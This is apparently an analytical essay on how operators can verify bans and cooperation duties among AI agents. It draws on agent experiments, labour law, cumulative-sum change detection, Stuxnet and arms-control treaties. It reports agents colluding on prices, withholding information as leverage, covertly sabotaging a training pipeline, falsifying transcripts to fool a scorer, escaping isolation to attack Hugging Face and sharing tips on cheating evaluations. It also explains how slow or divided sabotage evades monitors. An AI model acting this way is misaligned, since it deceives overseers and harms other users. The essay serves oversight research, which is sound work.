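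People who get the worse side of a bargain may not notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them, with no human involvement once trading began. In two of the four parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, with the same two people as buyer and seller.

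Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a difference that could be chance. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest effect, and deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average near 4. But if participants had clearly felt their disadvantage, some of these answers would probably have shown it.

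Bans have a practical advantage here, since an agent will usually notice that it has lost its account, while someone who got $38 for a bicycle may not know it could have sold for $65. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users with weaker agents lose significant amounts of money to those with stronger ones, so a platform that relied on complaints could miss large, systematic losses.

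The Opus agents broke no rule by getting better prices, so there may also have been nothing to complain about. Even instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices those participants had set. A checker who searched the instructions for signs of hard bargaining would therefore have learned little about who did well.

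### Measuring cooperation

Judging cooperation ought to be easier when agents lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 in this situation. For each model, ten copies worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could send a piece without penalty and keep their own copy. A public directory listed who held what, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks by always asking for information, sharing it and submitting tasks.

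Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that figure, while o3 reached only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request for o3, its groups reached 95% of the optimum, so they knew how to do the tasks. When the system made all the requests and o3 decided whether to share, its groups reached 15%. The agents were holding back information they could have sent at no loss to themselves. In their private reasoning, they often treated it as leverage, and one agent called a piece "a great bargaining chip". The researchers caution that such reasoning may rationalise a choice instead of causing it.

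An ordinary monitor could easily have missed this with o3-mini. In normal runs, its agents gave truthful answers to 94.6% of requests, the second-highest rate of the eight models, but they reached only 17% of the optimum when the system made every useful request automatically. The response rate also counted unrequested help, which is how Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 108%. An agent could therefore ignore some requests and still keep its response rate high by sending pieces nobody had asked for.

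Poor results can also come from incompetence. GPT-4.1-mini completed 6% of the optimum, and 14% when the system answered all its requests. A rule that judged agents by the group's output would have ranked it the least cooperative model, although much of its failure came from being unable to do the work. Yadav and colleagues could separate inability from unwillingness because they knew the best possible result and could rerun the game with parts of it automated, but few operators have either advantage.

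The researchers could, however, have used the log alone to check a narrower duty, one requiring an agent to send any requested piece it holds by the end of its next turn. Explicitly telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once also raised o3's output by 83% and GPT-5-mini's by 99%. Paying agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output.

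Anthropic had a similar measurement problem when it asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. One measure of coordination was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the agents merged into the main version. Swarms of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but they did so by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files and so had few conflicts with others. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

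If a platform enforced a duty to cooperate by setting a minimum merge rate, agents could comply by avoiding one another. Requiring them to edit shared files would be no better by itself, because the older models did that, produced conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Dividing up the work may have been sensible. Every model's finished games were bad, so they don't show which approach was better.

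An agent's silence can also be ambiguous. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A wrong vote might mean that an agent withheld its fact, failed to see that it mattered, or mentioned it and was ignored. The transcript can show whether an agent mentioned its fact and was ignored, but telling the other two cases apart requires judging what the agent understood.

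Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that agents may appear cooperative only because they aren't yet good at pursuing their own goals, and may behave differently when they recognise a test. It proposes testing separate properties instead, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that are no longer in its interest. That could help an operator decide which agents to admit, though it wouldn't show what an agent did in a particular negotiation.

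### When cooperation is unwelcome

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. All bought their goods at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they still colluded by using the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

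For the sellers, this was successful cooperation. Like agents in a truce, they shared information, avoided a costly conflict and reached an arrangement that suited them all. Unlike a truce, the arrangement came at their customers' expense. A checker who measured cooperation only by how well the participants did would have given the cartel the highest score.

Matching prices don't prove collusion either. Identical sellers that compete as hard as they can all charge roughly what the goods cost them, so their prices match too. The checker has to compare the price with the wholesale cost and with the price competition would have produced. Agents built on the same model can also behave alike without coordinating. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named their code branches "mvp-game-loop".

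In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of telling useful coordination from collusion. They argue that solving it may require a separate baseline of competitive behaviour for each field, and that in new uses of AI it may not be known what competitive behaviour should look like. A monitor will then punish helpful coordination if it is too aggressive and miss collusion if it is too weak.

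A ban on collusion can therefore be as hard to verify as a duty to cooperate. A ban on discussing prices is much easier to verify, at least where the operator controls and records every channel. Enforcing it would have caught the agents that agreed on minimum prices but not those that matched prices through the public listings. A duty to cooperate can also conflict with a ban on collusion. If an operator required agents to share all useful data, the sellers might have to exchange their wholesale costs, which is the kind of information that helps a cartel.

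### Checking the procedure instead

Someone who favours bargaining duties can reply that a checker can examine how the parties bargained without deciding whether their deal was fair. US labour law largely takes this approach. Under the National Labor Relations Act, which the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces, employers must bargain in good faith with their employees' union. The NLRB's *Collective bargaining* explains that unions owe employers the same duty. Both sides must meet at reasonable times and discuss pay and conditions in good faith, but an NLRB decision notes that the law doesn't force either side to accept a proposal or make a concession. By that standard, a 65/35 deal could be lawful, and so could a failure to agree.

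Some acts breach a duty to negotiate regardless of intent. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), a steel fabricator was negotiating with a union over merit increases, sick leave and wages when it gave raises to 20 of about 50 employees, changed the sick-leave rules and introduced automatic wage increases, all without consulting the union. The company argued that the National Labor Relations Board couldn't find a breach without first finding that it had negotiated in bad faith. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because changing a condition under negotiation without consulting the other side avoids the duty to negotiate much as a flat refusal would.

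The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* lists many other such acts. An employer may not refuse to sign an agreement it has reached, withhold relevant information the union requests, or end a contract without at least 60 days' written notice. These are fairly definite events that a checker can look for in the record.

The same list includes "surface bargaining", in which a party negotiates without trying to reach an agreement. The Board has to look at the whole course of conduct rather than any single act, and facts that are innocent individually may together show bad faith. Employers are allowed to bargain hard if they sincerely want an agreement, so a sincere employer and an insincere one can make the same offers at the same times. The content of proposals sometimes also matters. According to CalChamber's *Duty to Bargain in Good Faith*, an employer bargains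 in bad faith if it insists on proposals that would leave a union with almost no role in representing employees.

An operator could write similar rules for A and B's talks over computing time.

| Rule | What a complete log can show | What may still need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Take no hours while talks continue | Who took hours, and when | Whether the talks had already broken down |
| Answer each offer within ten minutes | The time of every offer and answer | Whether the answer was serious |
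| Hand over usage records on request | The request and the delivery | Whether the records were relevant and complete |
| Carry out the signed deal | The terms and the later allocations | Little, if the terms are precise |

Taking hours during the talks is equivalent to what the company did in *Katz*, and the rule against it is a ban within a duty to bargain. The other three rules require the agents to do something, but with a log, most of these requirements are almost as easy to check as the ban.

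These rules still leave some room for argument. The company in *Katz* claimed that the talks had already reached an impasse, and the NLRB had to examine the history of the negotiations before rejecting this. It also allows changes during talks when economic emergencies require prompt action. An agent that seized 20 hours could make similar excuses, so the operator should define in advance when talks end, for instance when either side sends a notice of withdrawal.

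A larger weakness is that an agent can follow every rule in the table while refusing to bargain. It could answer each offer within ten minutes by proposing 99 hours for itself and one for its rival, with a new, polite explanation each time. Sham negotiations are tedious and expensive for people, but a language model can keep one going for very little money. Anthropic's bake-off would also have passed a procedural check, because all three agents consented to it.

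The operator could require each new offer to concede something, which would go further than US labour law does. But agents could respond by starting with more extreme demands. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, o3 opened as a seller at about three times its minimum price, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller and still took 77% of the gains, the largest share of the five. A checker that counted concessions would have rated o3 the most accommodating seller.

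## Hidden, gradual and disguised interference

Duties to bargain are open to sham negotiation, and bans have a weak point of their own, which is that an agent may damage a rival without anyone noticing. On the server that A and B share, a breach by A could escape notice in four ways:

- A's act leaves no record that anyone else can read, like the non-observable faults in the lending example.
- The damage is small and spread over time, so that B's jobs fail slightly more often for weeks.
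- The damage looks like an accident or like another agent's work, as when agents in Anthropic's migration experiment deployed code that appeared to belong to a rival.
- Several agents divide the interference among themselves, and each one's part looks harmless.

Records can also be false. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined transcripts from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of these transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people, but a false entry can mislead a human reader just as well.

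In a test that Anthropic described in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training pipeline by substituting zeros for the numbers it was supposed to use. The run appeared to succeed, and the model disclosed the change only when asked directly. Agents' own reports are weak evidence, but asking for them takes almost no effort.

### Detecting a small change

Suppose 2% of B's jobs fail for ordinary reasons, and A's interference raises that rate. A few extra failures in one day are weak evidence of interference, so the operator needs a test that accumulates evidence over many jobs without causing too many false alarms. This is called sequential change detection, and one of its standard tools is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the general procedure. The following example applies CUSUM for an operator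 who suspects that B's failure rate has risen to 20%.

1. Score each job by the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability of its result at the suspected rate, divided by the probability at the normal rate. A failure scores ln(0.20/0.02) ≈ 2.30, and a success scores ln(0.80/0.98) ≈ −0.20.
2. Add each score to a running total that starts at zero.
3. Whenever the total falls below zero, reset it to zero. Otherwise a long run of good results would build up credit, and later failures would have to use it up before they counted.
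4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. To allow about one false alarm per million jobs, the operator can set the threshold at ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8.

Six failures in a row would set off this alarm, but a single failure would not. About 11 successes cancel out one failure's effect on the total. While B's jobs fail at the normal rate, the total tends to fall, so it stays near zero. At a failure rate of 20%, the total rises by about 0.3 per job on average.

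A simpler method, the Shewhart chart, judges each observation or batch alone. CUSUM also uses earlier observations, which helps most when the change is small. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with measurements whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a plot. CUSUM detected the change after 60 observations. A lower threshold would have detected it sooner but would also have raised a false alarm before the change.

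In 1971 Gary Lorden developed the first theory of how quickly such tests can work in the worst case, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts. If γ is the mean number of jobs between false alarms, then the average delay before a real alarm is approximately

delay ≈ ln γ / D

The approximation improves as false alarms become rarer, and in that limit no other test does better than CUSUM. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the results after the change differ from those before it. For a failure rate that rises from p₀ to p₁,

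D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

This is also the average score per job after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to language model output, explains the formula by noting that each observation supplies D units of evidence on average and the alarm requires ln γ units.

If sabotage raises B's failure rate to 20%, D is about 0.298, and the alarm takes 13.8/0.298 ≈ 46 jobs to go off. The next table compares this with slower sabotage. Extra failures are those beyond the normal 2%.

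| Failure rate under sabotage | Evidence per job (D) | Jobs before the alarm | Extra failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.298 | 46 | 8 |
| 5% | 0.0163 | 850 | 25 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 6,200 | 62 |

The slowest sabotage does more than seven times as much damage before the alarm as the fastest. For small increases, D shrinks with the square of the increase, so halving the increase makes the delay about four times as long and the total damage about twice as large.

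If B runs 10,000 jobs a day, the operator would detect the fast sabotage in about seven minutes and the slowest in about 15 hours. An agent racing to finish a migration may not have time for slow sabotage, which is a more serious threat on a server that runs for months.

Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much. Allowing one per thousand jobs instead of one per million only halves the delay, because ln 1,000 is half of ln 1,000,000. At 10,000 jobs a day, the operator would get about ten false alarms daily, and each could lead to a penalty for an innocent agent.

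These figures are also optimistic. They assume that B's jobs succeed or fail independently, but on a real server one fault can ruin many jobs at once, which makes false alarms more common. They also assume that the operator set the test for the right failure rate. A test set for 20% would mostly miss a rise to 3%, so an operator would have to run several tests side by side and accept false alarms from each.

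Sabotage is harder to detect when the saboteur knows the operator's limit on false alarms and chooses the size of the change accordingly. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that if the change is small enough, the detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. Real alarms then take about as long to arrive as false ones, so an alarm is little evidence of sabotage.

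### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm means only that B's failure rate has probably risen. The cause may be sabotage by A, but it may also be harder jobs from B's user, a disk wearing out, or an update to the model B runs on. A bug in one of A's scripts could raise the rate just as much as a malicious script.

CUSUM gives the operator a rough starting date for the change, which probably began around the last time the running total was at zero. After a jump to 20%, the operator might need to search the logs of only a few dozen jobs. After a rise to 3%, the search could cover thousands of jobs, and many other things will have changed on the server by then.

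Even if the operator establishes that A interfered, it may be impossible to attribute any particular failure to A. At a 3% failure rate, B has had about 187 failures by the time the alarm sounds, and about 125 of them would have happened anyway. If the interference never prevented a failure, the probability that it caused a given one is one in three at a 3% failure rate and nine in ten at a 20% rate. By the doubled-risk standard that Tian and Pearl discuss, B could claim compensation for its failures under fast sabotage but not under slow sabotage, although slow sabotage caused more failures before the alarm.

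The same noise can hide a lack of effort under a duty to cooperate. Suppose A must check B's jobs for errors before they run, and careful checking keeps the failure rate at 2%. If A becomes careless and the rate rises to 3%, the alarm again takes about 6,200 jobs to go off. The formula depends only on the two failure rates and the limit on false alarms, so the delay is the same whether A causes the extra failures or stops preventing them.

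CUSUM also needs a baseline period of normal conduct. If A sabotaged B's jobs or neglected its checks from the first day, the operator would take a 3% failure rate to be normal, and CUSUM would have no change to detect.

Once an operator suspects that something is wrong, bans are easier to verify than duties to cooperate. Sabotage usually requires an act the operator can search for, such as killing a process or altering a file. Under a duty to cooperate, a careless check may leave the same log entry as a careful one, such as "job reviewed, no errors found".

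### Stuxnet

Perhaps the best-documented case of slow sabotage is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that often broke on their own. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) traces the earliest known sample of Stuxnet to 2007, and *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) reports that this version was apparently active by late that year. It was designed to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while the control room's screens displayed normal readings. A version from 2009 instead changed the centrifuges' speed for less than an hour about once a month. Security researchers did not discover Stuxnet until 2010.

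Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. According to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, up to 10% of the plant's centrifuges could break in an ordinary year, or about 870 of the 8,692 it had at its peak. The plant therefore seems to have lost more centrifuges in a few months than it would in a normal year.

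That looked suspicious, but there were innocent explanations. Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had made or assembled the centrifuges badly, though this wouldn't explain why the machines took so long to fail. The plant also produced more enriched uranium in those months, which helped hide the damage. Albright's team concluded that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but couldn't confirm that the plant used the type of equipment the software targeted. Langner also accepts that the problems could in theory have had another cause.

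Langner argues that the attackers behind Stuxnet kept the damage low on purpose. They could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily, so they chose "continuous periodical choking" instead. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's programme back by two years, and that destroying every working centrifuge at once would not have caused a longer delay, because Iran had so many spares.

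A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet after the 2009 version spread more aggressively and behaved strangely on ordinary computers. The broken centrifuges had not exposed it, and Langner thinks the earlier version might never have been found without the later one. A CUSUM test on the centrifuges might have alerted the engineers sooner, but they would still have had to find the software to prove sabotage. The same is likely true on a shared server, where the operator should treat a statistical alarm as a reason to start looking for the act of interference.

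### Interference divided among agents

An operator who watches agents one at a time may miss what they do together. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used its model Claude for espionage. As Anderson recounts, the group had Claude split harmful tasks into parts that looked benign and give them to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the harmful tasks that these parts made up. Anderson knows of no current monitoring protocol that does more than follow each agent separately.

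The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also divided their work. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they could all reach Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, and used it as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
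| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes Artifactory unavailable |
| 5 to 8 July | OpenAI's security team responds and rebuilds Artifactory, which also erases the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover what the agents are doing |

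Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. OpenAI's account differs slightly because one of its teams had seen the board in late May, but the people leading the response in July didn't know about it or what it meant. They dealt with an outage and some security flaws, then resumed the evaluations. The agents still had the same difficult tasks and still shared a service, and the new board was running by 8 July.

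Wijk and colleagues report that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Someone who read only one of those nine transcripts might have struggled to tell where the assignment came from.

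The 4 July outage is the part of this incident closest to a breach of a ban on disabling others. OpenAI attributes it to sustained, high-volume activity by agents. If that activity came from many agents making ordinary requests, catching it would have required a limit on their combined traffic.

However, the incident only partly supports the view that following agents separately doesn't work. Many of these agents openly discussed in their reasoning whether the attack was unauthorised. OpenAI later tested its current monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, on records of the incident and found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It hadn't been running such monitors on these evaluations. The agents had broken a simple ban on communicating and left thousands of messages as evidence, so the main problem was that nobody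 who understood the evidence was looking at it.

### What an operator can do about it

**Redundancy** can narrow down the explanations for a rise in failures. An operator could rerun some of B's jobs on a machine that A can't reach. If the failure rate has risen only on the shared server, harder jobs or a bad model update are unlikely to be the cause. But the second machine has to be independent. SecurityWeek has reported on Fast16, sabotage software from 2005 that subtly altered calculations. It could spread to other machines, so repeating a calculation on one of them might have given the same wrong answer.

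Redundancy can also hide damage. The Natanz plant could isolate a broken centrifuge and keep running, and Langner notes that the operators were used to seeing broken machines on their screens. A server that automatically retries B's failed jobs could also hide sabotage, unless it counts every retry as a failure.

**Planted test tasks** can make sabotage easier to detect because they rarely fail otherwise. Suppose very simple planted jobs normally fail 0.1% of the time, and sabotage adds one percentage point, as it did when B's failure rate rose from 2% to 3%. The alarm then goes off after about 840 planted jobs instead of 6,200 ordinary ones. If only one job in ten is planted, however, it takes 8,400 jobs in all to reach 840 planted ones. Scoring both kinds together is faster, setting off the alarm after about 3,800 jobs in all.

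Testing A with planted jobs works only if A treats them like any others. Duties are also easier to test this way than bans. The operator can plant a faulty job at any time to see whether A checks B's work and catches the fault, but to test whether A would sabotage B, the operator has to create a tempting opportunity that A doesn't recognise as a trap.

Badly designed tests may provoke misconduct. The evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A planted task should therefore have an honest solution, or at least let the agent report that it can't find one.

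**Health checks by third parties** are well suited to verifying bans on disabling other agents. An outside program could try to log in to B's account every minute, and would soon detect a lockout even if A had erased every trace of it from the server's logs. The program has to make its own measurements, because a checker that relied on the screens at Natanz would have received normal readings. The program would not detect slow interference any sooner than another observer with the same data.

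Outsiders can sometimes find what a company has missed or not disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the wiki to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations, and OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so almost any change detector would have raised an alarm within a few posts, but apparently nobody was running one.

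**Limits on access** can make some breaches impossible, so the operator has less to detect. If every agent has its own account and a fixed share of memory and bandwidth, A can't gradually crowd out B. The operator then has to verify the barrier between the agents instead of their conduct, and can do this in advance by trying to break through it. OpenAI is building stronger isolation between its systems and using its own models to test that isolation continuously.

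Barriers can fail. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its agents before the incident, but they escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package service. Even a barrier that fails makes suspicious conduct easier to recognise. If A has no permission to touch B's files and no reason to try, one logged attempt may be better evidence against A than thousands of B's results.

Access limits help much less with duties to cooperate, because removing A's permissions can't make it check B's jobs carefully. They can also block useful conduct, such as adding files to a shared folder.

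## What arms-control verification shows about bans and obligations

States have checked for decades whether other states obey bans and carry out duties, often when those states were good at hiding things. Arms-control treaties contain both kinds of rule, sometimes in the same treaty, so they offer a rough test of whether bans are easier to verify. The table sorts some treaty provisions by what a verifier has to establish.

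| Provision | Kind of rule | What a checker has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Possess no intermediate-range missiles (INF Treaty, 1987) | Ban | Whether a single such missile exists |
| Keep only a certain number while destroying the rest (INF Treaty) | Limit | How many there are |
| Destroy declared chemical weapons (Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993) | Duty of performance | Whether each item on a list is gone |
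| Keep no other chemical weapons (same convention) | Ban | Whether the list is complete |
| Develop no biological weapons (Biological Weapons Convention, 1972) | Ban | What a laboratory's work is for |
| Divert no nuclear material to weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968) | Ban | Whether any material is missing or undeclared |
| Negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith (same treaty) | Duty of performance | Whether a state is sincerely seeking agreement |

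### Why a total ban was easier to check than a limit

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and required both countries to destroy the ones they had. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) reports that the United States had destroyed 846 missiles by June 1991 and the Soviet Union 1,846.

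The United States and the Soviet Union nearly chose a limit instead of a ban. In October 1986 their leaders agreed that each side could keep 100 warheads, and the Soviet Union accepted a total ban only in July 1987. US officials then said a ban would be much simpler to police, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, and dropped a plan to station inspectors at missile factories.

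One photograph of a missile is enough to prove a breach of a ban on such missiles, but not a breach of a limit of 100, because the missile may be one of those permitted. To prove that a country has exceeded the limit, an inspector has to count all its missiles at about the same time, even though many of them move around on trucks.

The INF Treaty shows how much work a count takes, because it limited how many missiles each side could keep while destroying the rest. In the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), the State Department explained that after 29 months neither side could deploy missiles able to carry more than 180 warheads in total. Each missile counted as carrying the maximum for its type, and nobody counted the warheads themselves. A Soviet SS-20, which could carry three, therefore used up three of the 180 even if it was empty. Both sides also had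 to exchange lists of their missiles and report each transfer between sites within 48 hours of completing it.

The ban was less simple than US officials had hoped. In the final weeks of the talks, it emerged that the first stage of the banned SS-20 was practically identical to that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and one factory made both. Bohlen and colleagues write that this would have wrecked the treaty if the negotiators hadn't found a way to deal with it. US inspectors got a permanent post at the factory gates after all, and Soviet inspectors got one at a plant in Utah.

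A sighting proves a breach only if the checker can recognise what it has seen. The treaty dealt with look-alikes partly by shifting the burden of proof. Soviet crews usually kept their missiles in launch canisters, and any canister of the type used for an SS-20 counted as an SS-20 unless its owner could convince the other side that it wasn't. Similarly, the operator of a shared server could treat any unregistered program that can kill other agents' processes as a weapon until its owner shows that it is a maintenance tool.

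These rules helped with missiles that someone had seen, but they couldn't show that there were no others. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's chief opponent, argued that the Soviet Union might have hundreds more SS-20s than it had admitted. To address secret production, the treaty banned flight tests, which are hard to hide. A country might still build missiles in secret, but it would be less confident that they worked.

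A limit can have some of the simplicity of a ban. Thomas (1989), in *Verification of Limits on Long-range Nuclear SLCMs*, studied cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines. The US Navy planned to deploy about 4,000 on about 200 vessels. More than 80% would be non-nuclear, but they looked nearly identical to the nuclear ones. Thomas considered a scheme in which inspectors would tag each permitted missile at the factory or during maintenance, which took place about every three years. An untagged missile later found at a maintenance depot would be evidence of a breach, however many tagged ones there were. A platform that caps the number of agents could similarly give each permitted agent a signed credential and treat any agent without one as a breach.

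Tags don't reveal missiles that inspectors never see. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, considered both limiting and banning nuclear cruise missiles at sea while still allowing conventional ones. According to OTA's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles*, monitoring could not have detected secret stockpiles or small secret deployments under either approach, but it could have made cheating harder by forcing a cheater to use secret facilities.

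### The dispute over a Russian missile

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the Arms Control Association's *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?* notes. When the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, neither side had a right to inspect the other's bases. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* argues that the dispute exposed gaps in the treaty's means of verification.

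The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) describes how slowly the case developed. Press reports suggest that US officials noticed worrying activity as early as 2008. They raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014, but did not identify the missile or give their evidence. They released the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017 and a fuller explanation a year later.

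According to the US, Russia split its tests into two sets that each looked permissible. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, as if testing a short-range weapon. US officials said the combined tests let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. AI agents can similarly disguise a harmful task by dividing it into parts that look harmless.

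Russia admitted that the missile existed but denied that it could fly that far. It said that a test at maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to reporters and foreign military officers. US officials stayed away, arguing that a canister on display could not show how far the missile could fly.

The treaty's definitions made this harder to settle. For a new type of ballistic missile, range meant the greatest distance it had flown in tests. For a new type of cruise missile, range meant the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. Test records can establish the first distance, but the second depends on how far the missile would go on a flight that may never have taken place. Even this act-based ban therefore required a counterfactual judgment, because it defined the banned object by what it could do.

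The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. The arms-control project Deep Cuts reports that the two sides never resolved the dispute, and cites a US estimate that the missile could fly up to 2,350 kilometres. The US government may well have had conclusive evidence, and its NATO allies called on Russia to return to compliance. But the US published too little for a neutral outsider to check. A single observation is enough to prove a breach only if the accuser is willing to share the evidence.

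### Destroying declared weapons and finding hidden ones

A duty to act produced one of the clearest successes in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the destruction. The United States destroyed the last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then, the OPCW (2023) had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 metric tonnes.

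The OPCW can give such a precise figure because its inspectors started from a list and could verify the destruction of each item on it. The duty also had a deadline, originally 2007 with a possible extension to 2012. The United States missed the extended deadline by 11 years, which was clear without an investigation.

The convention also forbids members to keep undeclared weapons, a ban that is much harder to verify. The OPCW was careful to announce only that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed. The news site This Is Beirut mentioned suspicions that some states have secret reserves in its report on the announcement.

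The two results can differ widely, as they did in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. The last of these left the country in June 2014, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified that all of them had been destroyed. Despite a civil war, Syria had met its duty to destroy what it declared.

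In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. By then, OPCW staff had spent three years questioning gaps in Syria's declaration. The government amended the declaration repeatedly but left most of the gaps unresolved. After the government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate. In 2025 the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been involved in the weapons programme, beyond the 26 Syria had declared.

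An agent on a shared server could satisfy an operator in the same misleading way. It might list its scripts for killing other processes and delete each one while the operator watched. The operator would then have strong evidence that the listed scripts were gone, but almost none about whether the agent had others.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. It bans making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful or protective work can't justify. A laboratory may grow anthrax either to test a vaccine or to make a weapon, so even an inspector inside it would have to judge the purpose of the work.

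The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected a programme existed, but they began to learn its scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

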